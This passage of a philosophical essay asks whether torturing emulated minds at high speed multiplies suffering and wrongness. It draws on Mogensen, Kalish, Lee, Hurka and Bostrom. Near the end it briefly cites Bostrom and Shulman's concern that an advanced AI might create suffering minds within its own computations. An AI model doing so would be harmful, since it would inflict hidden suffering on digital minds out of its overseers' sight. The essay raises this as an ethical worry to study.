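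This is convincing for racing thoughts but applies much less to emulations, because an operator who raises k speeds up the pain along with the thoughts. If the emulation's virtual room speeds up too, time would feel normal to it on Phillips and Arstila's theory. Someone could reject felt duration completely and still think that an emulation at k = 1,000 goes through about 17 hours of toothache in a clock minute.

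It would also be hard in practice to compare different kinds of minds by speed of thought, because thought has no natural unit. Mogensen compares this to saying whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. An emulation is an easier case than a honeybee, because one can count how often it goes through the same thoughts as its original.

### Counting frames

The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme suggests that consciousness comes in separate frames, each of which we experience as one unit of time, so an event that takes up more frames feels longer. Experiments on vision give the view some support but leave it unclear what a frame would be. If this idea is correct, a frame of pain might seem to be the natural unit for measuring suffering, and a mind with more frames per second would suffer more.

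Minds without frames cause trouble for this proposal. Nothing we know about consciousness requires it to be divided up, and a smooth analogue machine might have experiences that flow without a break. Mogensen asks how many experiences such a mind has during an hour of pain, and finds three possible answers:

- There may be no number at all, in which case we cannot compare its pain with anyone else's.
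- There may be infinitely many, in which case its briefest twinge contains as many experiences as its longest illness, and more than any human illness.
- It may have a single experience for as long as it stays conscious, in which case eight hours of pain are no worse than one second.

All three answers are absurd as measures of suffering, so the number of frames cannot be what makes a longer pain worse for every possible mind. It might still matter for minds that have frames, but that would need an explanation, and Mogensen considers two.

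One explanation is that a mind with more frames feels finer changes in pain. If the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and a pain alternates rapidly between 2 and 8, a mind that blends the two feels a steady 5, with a badness of 25. A mind that feels them separately has an average badness of 34, because the peaks add more than the dips take away. But it is a guess that minds blend pain this way, and the explanation fails for steady pain, since a constant 5 would have a badness of 25 in both minds. It would not apply to a faster emulation either, because speeding up the whole program leaves the detail within each subjective second unchanged.

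In *The Subject in Subjective Time* (2024), a master's thesis written partly in reply to Mogensen, Kalish makes a different objection to frames. If extra frames sped up a person's experience but not their thinking, the person would experience the end of a conversation before taking part in it. Since this makes no sense, extra frames alone would only give experience a finer grain, like a film shot with a better camera, and experience would speed up only if thinking did too.

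### The ceiling on gappy pain

Mogensen's other explanation is that we may be unconscious between frames. Pain would then come in short bursts, and nobody would notice the gaps because the recent past seems continuous during each burst. If time feels slow when the bursts come more often, pain fills more of each minute that feels slow, which is clearly worse.

This explanation puts a limit on how much worse the pain can get. Let each burst last x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds. The share of time filled with pain is

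x / (x + y)

If the bursts stay the same length and come more often, the gaps shrink. Once they have disappeared, the share is 1, and no more pain can fit in. The greatest possible increase is therefore

1 ÷ [x / (x + y)] = (x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

If pain comes in bursts of 50 milliseconds with gaps of 50 milliseconds between them, it normally fills half of each minute, so slowing felt time can at most double the pain in that minute. If the gaps last 150 milliseconds, slowing felt time can at most quadruple it. These figures are invented, since nobody knows whether the gaps exist or how long they would be.

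For pain to become a million times worse in this way, the gaps would have to be 999,999 times as long as the bursts. A person with 50-millisecond bursts of consciousness would have one about every 14 hours. Ordinary life is not like that, whether or not experience comes in frames, so this model cannot support the idea that a millionfold speed-up makes each clock second of pain a million times worse.

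For an emulation, even the ceiling is too high, because it assumes that the bursts keep their length while the gaps shrink. Raising k shortens both by the same factor, so pain would still fill half of each clock minute in the first example, and the speed-up would add nothing. Mogensen points out that the explanation was already about clock time, since on that explanation pain is worse because it fills more clock time.

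The ceiling disappears if the frames have no duration. Kalish credits Michael St. Jules with the point that we would then have to count the frames instead of adding up their lengths, so twice as many frames would contain twice as much pain. Kalish thinks such frames are unlikely because there is no obvious reason why sight, hearing and pain would produce them at the same instants. If they didn't, a person would almost never see something and feel pain at the same time.

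### Two people with the same pain

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, begins with an intuition that favours the principle. You must spend one hour by the clock in pain, at the same constant intensity either way, and can choose whether every process in your brain runs at normal or double speed. Most people would choose normal speed, because the fast hour seems equivalent to two hours of pain. Lee rejects the natural explanation, that the fast hour has twice the built-in felt length, and argues that no experience has such a property.

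Illusions provide part of the evidence that experience has no single felt length that can stretch. When an unusual sound interrupts a series of identical ones, it seems to last longer than the others. A light flickering at the same moment does not seem to flicker more slowly, as it should if the listener's whole experience had stretched.

Lee also argues that each brief experience presents a short stretch of time all at once. When you hear one note follow another, a single experience contains both notes and their order. A longer period of consciousness is just a series of these experiences, with no felt length beyond what each of them presents.

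Lee doubts that the amount of information a mind processes can provide the missing measure. Closing your eyes greatly reduces the information reaching your mind, but it does not make time speed up. Hearing can separate events that sight cannot, yet time does not pass more slowly in hearing than in sight. The brain might use the flow of information as a clock, so that a richer flow makes time seem longer, but the flow would then cause the feeling of duration rather than be that feeling. A creature with no internal clock could take in plenty of information and have no sense of duration.

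Lee compares two people, Slowly and Quickly, who each have a steady pain for five clock minutes. Time passes slowly for Slowly, who can fit more thoughts into the five minutes, and the pain seems longer to Slowly afterwards. But the two feel exactly the same pain at every moment, so Lee concludes, strangely, that the pains themselves do not differ. The moments of five and fifteen minutes of steady pain in one ordinary person can be matched in the same way, so those pains would also differ only in clock time and in how long they seem in retrospect.

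Mogensen and Lee use the same mathematical trick but reach different conclusions. Mogensen is sure that the longer pain is worse, and infers that pains can feel alike at every moment and still differ in badness. Lee takes seriously the possibility that nothing in the pains themselves grounds our preference for the shorter one. If so, there may be no straightforward way to add up pain over time, by any measure of time, which would be a problem for almost every theory of welfare. Most people would sooner give up a theory of consciousness than believe that, and it wouldn't support replacing subjective time with clock time.

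Perfectly steady pain is also rare. Imprisonment consists largely of events, such as a night of grief followed by a morning when the prisoner remembers where they are. An emulation that lives through a thousand years in a day has 365,000 such nights, while a human in the next cell has one. The two experiences can't be matched, because most of the emulation's nights have no counterpart in the human's day. Someone who measures pain by clock time can still answer that each night is extremely short, but not that the emulation is merely having the human's experience with faster thoughts in the background.

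### Measuring by how much of a person there is

Kalish tries to find a reason for the intuition that subjective time counts. Kalish borrows an arcade from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, where customers put on a headset and live a whole life in a few minutes, and compares three games that each take the same few minutes. In the first, your brain runs fast enough for you to live through decades. In the second, you play an ordinary game at normal speed. In the third, you also play at normal speed, but with false memories of decades that never happened.

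If the average feeling is the same in all three cases, they are equal when measured by clock time. The first and third also leave you with the same memories when you take off the headset. Yet the first seems to matter far more than the other two. Kalish wants to explain why without treating the extra decades as another false impression.

The usual way to total an experience is to add up its value at each moment of clock time:

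∫ E(t) dt

Here E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t. Kalish replaces this with

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

where T′(t) is how fast the person's mind is running at that moment. For an emulation at a constant speed, T′(t) is just k. If a pain has a value of −5 per second and lasts for 60 clock seconds, the first formula gives −300 at every speed, and the second gives −300,000 at k = 1,000. If the operator switches from normal speed to k = 1,000 halfway through, the second formula gives −150,150, nearly all of it from the second half.

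Which formula seems natural may depend on what someone thinks morality is about. Kalish distinguishes two views. Some people see persons as containers for value, so they ask how much pain the world contains. Others start from the persons and ask how much pain happens to them. On the second view, speeding up a mind puts more of the person into each clock second, so there is more of the person to suffer during that second.

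According to Kalish, Mogensen responded by asking why a person should be identified with their thoughts, which speed up, and not with their feelings. If we are our feelings, the argument has not yet shown that there is more of us in a faster second. Kalish found this reply quite credible and looked for an answer in how we measure other things that happen in a brain. When a brain runs twice as fast, its neurons fire twice as many times per second, and we count that as twice as much firing. People who add up experience by clock time are using a method nobody would use for firing, which is to take snapshots at equal clock intervals and conclude that the slower brain did more firing because each firing appears in more snapshots.

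This is the best argument in the thesis. It shows that measuring by clock time is a choice, not something we can learn from experience. It doesn't quite establish the alternative, because researchers can count neural firings but have no agreed unit for pain. A brain with twice as many neurons might also have twice as many firings during the same headache, but few people would say the headache lasted twice as long. So the count would have to measure the headache's progress from beginning to end, regardless of how many neurons produce it.

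Kalish admits to only almost believing the theory. One remaining doubt concerns mental states in which nothing changes. If a mind could be frozen in a single state of pain, there would be no events to count, yet an hour in that state might still be worse than a second. Subjective time is much harder to apply to such a state than to a prison sentence full of events. Even so, Kalish could not accept a million subjective years of agony compressed into half a second to avoid one ordinary second of it.

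### What each clock would tell an operator

The two measures come apart for emulations:

| Experience | Length by clock time | Length by subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Toothache for one clock hour at k = 1,000 | 1 hour | About 42 days |
| Thousand-year sentence at k = 1,000,000 | 8.8 hours | 1,000 years |
| A minute of burning pain at k = 1/10,000 | About a week | 1 minute |

If pain counts by clock time, Roache's thousand years of hard labour are no worse than one long day of it, and an operator who wanted to make prisoners suffer more should slow them down. The minute of burning in the last row would be as bad as a week of burning, even though the victim would experience only a minute. One reader of Mogensen's forum post accepted a similar result. In the reader's model, an experience consists of separate instants, and running it at half speed repeats each one, so a life with two units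 of welfare becomes a life with four. On this model, running the same simulated world at half speed would double the happiness in it.

These results make it hard to accept clock time as the measure of an emulation's suffering. Mogensen does not try to prove that clock time is the right measure, and has given some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself. He challenges defenders of felt duration to explain what it is and why it should matter. That challenge still stands, but people who care about subjective time can answer that they never meant the feeling of time dragging. They have yet to explain how to measure a pain that does not change.

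Even a small chance that pain counts in subjective time matters at high speeds. After studying the question, Mogensen put the chance of morally relevant differences in animals' rates of experience at between 10% and 30%, compared with Schukraft's 70%. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the view that an emulation's pain counts in subjective time and a 90% chance to the view that it counts by the clock. At k = 1,000, they should expect each clock second of the emulation's pain to be about 101 times as bad as a second of the same pain in a human (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1).

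## Whether the wrong grows with the speed

Suppose that pain counts in subjective time, so an hour of agony at k = 1,000 is as bad as 1,000 hours at human speed. Running the program for that hour may still not be 1,000 times as wrong as running it for an hour at human speed, because the wrongness of an act need not match the badness of its outcome. If a hardware fault speeds up an emulation with toothache, the result may be terrible although nobody has acted wrongly. A torturer whose machine breaks down after one second has caused little pain but has still done something seriously wrong.

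### How one wrong can be worse than another

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, accepts that an act is either wrong or not, but argues that wrongs differ in seriousness. He compares this to height. Everyone is either over six feet tall or not, but some people are over by one inch and others by ten. A more serious wrong calls for more guilt, blame and punishment, though blame also depends on the person's state of mind. An operator who believed a mind was running at normal speed when it was running 1,000 times as fast is less to blame for the extra pain than one who knew.

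Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have the most direct way to measure how serious a wrong is. Norcross (2006) argues that they should evaluate actions only in terms that come in degrees. Hurka measures a consequentialist wrong by the gap between the good someone should have done and the good they did. A person who should save ten people from drowning, but saves only six to avoid missing a television show, falls short by four lives.

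Compared with leaving an emulation in peace, torturing it adds all the pain it feels. Raising its speed k from 1 to 1,000 for one clock hour therefore makes the wrong 1,000 times as serious, if every subjective hour hurts equally. But if the torturer was going to run 1,000 subjective hours anyway, raising k only finishes them sooner, without changing how serious the wrong is.

People who think torture violates a right can hold that the torturer violates it within the first second. Whether continuing makes the violation more serious depends on the theory. Kant forbade treating people merely as a means, and Hurka points out that treating someone this way has no degrees. By that standard, a minute of torture is as wrong as a thousand years of it, and an insincere promise to have lunch is as wrong as murder. Hurka considers this a strong objection to Kant's theory.

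W. D. Ross's theory avoids that result because its duties vary in strength. The duty not to torture someone for a thousand years can be stronger than the duty not to do it for a minute, though not necessarily in proportion to the time. Suppose, for illustration, that violating the right counts for 1,000 points and each subjective hour adds one. One hour of torture then scores 1,001 and 1,000 hours score 2,000, so a thousandfold speed-up roughly doubles the wrong.

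Someone who thinks torture is always wrong can forbid it without knowing k, but would still want to know k when deciding which of two torturers to stop first. McMahan (2008) argues in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* that the case against torture cannot plausibly be absolute. If saving enough lives could justify torture, speed affects how many are enough. An interrogator who speeds up a captive a thousandfold violates a stronger duty, and saves no more lives unless the extra speed gets the answer in time.

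### Turning victims against themselves

The amount of harm may not explain why torture seems so much worse than other wrongs. A commenter on the philosopher Pruss's (2009) blog post about torture points out that knocking someone out of the way of a car may harm them more than punching them in the face, yet only the punch is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture*, torture wrongs its victims both by making them suffer and by deliberately taking away much of their control over their decisions.

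The philosopher David Sussman went further in a 2005 article, "What's Wrong with Torture?" The blog post *What makes torture wrong, according to David Sussman* (2010) quotes his main claim, that torture makes victims collude against themselves through their own feelings. They experience themselves as powerless "yet actively complicit" in their own violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of a victim who cares about nothing except pleasing the torturer.

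On this account, the wrong of torture would not grow in proportion to k. A prisoner who has turned against themselves after a month does not do so a thousand more times over the following centuries, though they may have to live in that condition for much longer. Speed mainly makes it easier to bring a prisoner to that point, as when the technician in "White Christmas" breaks a copy's will in seconds.

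A human torturer could hardly take part at very high speeds. When k is a million, a torturer who reacted to the prisoner's pleading within a quarter of a second would seem to the prisoner to take nearly three days. A machine left running unattended may cause far more suffering than any interrogator could, but without the relationship that Sussman thought made torture distinctive. A program running at the prisoner's speed could restore that relationship by taking the torturer's role.

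The encyclopedia objects that some victims never give in. The South African activist Steve Biko seems to have been prepared to die rather than let his torturers break his will. The encyclopedia also describes a hostage who finds it easier to resist because the police will arrive within an hour. Speeding up a mind can weaken its resistance as well as prolong its pain, because at k = 1,000 the hostage would have to hold out for six weeks, and a 24-hour legal limit on police custody would become 2.7 years.

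### Four ways to reach 1,000 hours

An operator can produce 1,000 subjective hours of pain by running one mind for longer, running it faster, copying it or repeating the same hour. The table assumes that every hour hurts equally. Two hours count as distinct only if the victim's experience differs between them, and clock time is the total across all running minds.

| How the operator does it | Subjective time | Clock time | Distinct hours |
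|---|---|---|---|
| One mind at human speed for 1,000 clock hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 |
| One mind at k = 1,000 for one clock hour | 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 1,000 |
| 1,000 identical copies at human speed for one clock hour | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1 |
| One hour at human speed, replayed 1,000 times with memory wiped | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1 |

If pain counts by subjective time, all four cases are equally bad. If it counts by clock time, the speed-up is a thousand times less bad than the others. Copying and replaying are less bad only if an exact duplicate of an experience adds no further harm.

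Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that an exact duplicate of a brain in pain adds to the total pain. If it did not, pain would be no reason to object to copying a brain in agony, and torturing you would matter less if an exact copy of your brain state existed elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere already. If duplicates added nothing, nobody could then cause any new pain.

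The opposing view also implies that a person's consciousness depends on distant events. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight because it entered a state that existed nowhere else, then stop two minutes later because it reached a state that some other brain had already been in. Bostrom found only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended the view. Zuboff imagined a surgeon swapping the parts of two identical brains on an operating table, piece by piece, until each brain is where the other was. He argued that you never move but end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that two streams of experience could continue throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

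If exact duplicates counted only once, torturing 1,000 copies would do no more harm than torturing one, as long as they all had the same wallpaper. Because a tiny change stops copies from being identical, giving each copy wallpaper of a different colour would make the torture 1,000 times as bad, which is hard to believe.

Bostrom's view also has the odd consequence that an engineer who ran a second computer alongside the first, only to check for errors, would double the suffering. Duplicating a single component would not, because its outputs would merge before they amounted to a separate mind. Bostrom thinks that in intermediate cases a computer produces a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of a pain that feels exactly like a whole one.

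Even if the four methods are equally bad, they may not be equally wrong. With the invented points for violating a right, torturing one mind for 1,000 hours scores 2,000, while torturing 1,000 copies for an hour each scores 1,001,000, because each copy has its own right. On Sussman's account, the single long ordeal may be worse, since it is more likely to turn the victim against themselves. Many people would also rather have a thousand people suffer for an hour each than have one person suffer for six weeks without a break.

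The replayed hour is harder to classify because the operator wrongs one person, but may do so afresh each time. The victim never wears out or learns what to expect, while an interrogator can learn from each attempt which threats work best.

### Long discomfort and short agony

A speed-up makes a mind suffer for longer but does not make its pain more intense. It could therefore make a mild punishment as bad as torture only if longer duration can make up for lower intensity. The simplest rule multiplies intensity by duration. Under this rule, if agony is 10,000 times as intense as a dull headache, one year of agony is as bad as 10,000 years of headache. At k = 1,000,000, an emulation would experience those 10,000 years in less than four days of outside time.

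Some philosophers reject this rule and hold that no amount of mild discomfort can be worse than one instance of extreme suffering. Critics attribute this view to scope neglect, the tendency to ignore how many victims there are. People seem equally bad at imagining very long times. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, contrasts scope neglect with "intensity neglect". People who cannot imagine a million years of boredom may also be unable to imagine the worst pain.

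This view faces a problem, however. Most people would think ten years of very slightly milder pain worse than one year of agony. If the pain keeps getting very slightly milder and lasting ten times as long, it eventually becomes only a headache, though an immensely long one. Anyone who denies that the headache is worse than the year of agony must either find a step at which the extra time stops making up for a tiny loss of intensity, or accept that a series of changes for the worse can lead to something that is not worse.

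Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines a related argument about whole lives. It has two main premises:

1. There is some number of horribly tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, that is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many happy lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are only just not worth living makes the whole addition bad.

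Suppose one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones, so a single tortured life must also outweigh any number of happy ones.

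The argument also assumes, mainly, that any two populations can be ranked, that these rankings are transitive, and that unaffected people make no difference to the ranking. If the argument succeeds, no number of happy copies could make up for torturing a single copy. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, which seems to imply that it would be better if all sentient life ended.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* is unsigned but probably by Magnus Vinding. It argues that the conclusion does not require extinction, because someone who accepts it may also think that killing people or frustrating their wishes is very bad. It also questions whether extinction would be bad if people voluntarily stopped having children.

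Mogensen and the reply also disagree about Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Some citizens leave when they learn this. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise because the city is wronging the child, not because the child's suffering outweighs everyone else's happiness. Leaving the city does nothing to help the child. Mogensen also imagines a case where the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the misery, although rescuing the child would destroy that happiness. In this case, Mogensen is less sure that the child's suffering should take priority.

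The reply points out that the child's suffering, though horrific, is far from the worst possible. If the cellar were sped up to k = 1,000,000, the city would be using the child in the same way, but the child would experience 114 years of misery for every hour that passed in the city. Anyone who became more opposed to the arrangement on learning this would be objecting to more than the city's use of a child.

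### Whom to rescue first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle implies that rescuers should usually help a fast mind in pain before a human, because the fast mind experiences more pain during the same delay. At k = 1,000,000, it experiences 114 years for every hour it waits. This priority need not mean that fast minds matter more. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings with equal moral status may deserve different treatment if they have different interests at stake. They give the example of offering a life-saving treatment to a younger person over an older one because the younger person will benefit more. Speed could affect priority in the same way by changing how much pain a delay causes.

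A strict rule might still leave human patients waiting forever, because there could always be another fast mind in pain. Uploads might raise their own speed to jump the queue. Bostrom and Shulman allow that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them. A hospital could likewise ignore any increase in speed that a patient chose after asking for help.

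Pausing the emulation would often avoid the choice. An operator could save its state, stop the program, treat the human and then return to the emulation. If nobody is conscious while the program is stopped, the pause stops the pain whether pain is measured in clock time or subjective time. Slowing the program is riskier, because it would prolong the pain if clock time is the right measure. Restarting from the saved state would resume the pain, so the operator would need to fix its cause first.

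A short pause to stop severe pain seems no more objectionable than giving an unconscious patient emergency treatment, but it could still do some harm. If the emulation has children who also run at k = 1,000,000, an hour's pause separates them for 114 of their years, unless the operator pauses the children too. An indefinite pause is more serious, since a mind that nobody ever restarts loses the rest of its life, just as a deleted mind does. The operator should therefore set a restart date and make someone responsible for meeting it. If the emulation can consent or refuse, there is little excuse for not asking it in advance.

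### Cruelty that nobody sees

Some writers worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay on fat-tailed distributions, in which rare extreme cases can account for much of the total. Cruelty to digital minds might follow this pattern. Suppose a million people own computers that can run emulations, and only one owner is cruel. That owner could cause a million subjective years of suffering, an average of one year per owner, by running 1,000 copies at k = 1,000 for a year.

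Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could create, imprison and severely mistreat digital minds "all within a computer", where nobody else would see it. They suggest digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. An advanced AI might also create suffering minds within its own thoughts, which they call "mind crime". They also oppose making digital minds suffer for entertainment. Contented digital actors could instead play characters in pain, as human actors do, provided they don't create characters in their own minds that really suffer.

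If the cost of computing rises in proportion to speed, a fixed budget buys the same number of subjective hours at any speed. But a high speed lets the operator finish before anyone notices. An inspector who checked a computer at one random moment each month would have about a 1 in 720 chance of catching a run that lasted an hour, and at k = 1,000,000 that run would contain 114 subjective years.

One objection is that these estimates multiply made-up numbers, since nobody knows how many owners would want to torture an emulation. The danger is even harder to weigh if no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Mogensen notes the objection that such theories lead to absurd results under uncertainty. For example, if any chance of torture outweighed every ordinary benefit, people could hardly justify doing anything. Cheap precautions, such as keeping a record of what large computers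 run, can be justified without so strict a theory.

Enforcement would be difficult even if everyone agreed on the rules. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor privately owned computers that could house digital minds, which would give governments a great deal of power over private life. They propose a digital inspector that would examine a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place and discard its memories of everything else. Anyone could check its source code. But they concede that encryption might make some things easier to hide. An inspector would also have to recognise a suffering mind, and philosophers disagree about which programs are conscious.

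A legal limit on speed would give inspectors more time. At k = 10, an hour of undetected torture would contain ten subjective hours instead of 114 years. But an owner could get around the limit by running many slow copies, so the law would also have to restrict how much computing power anyone could use without supervision.
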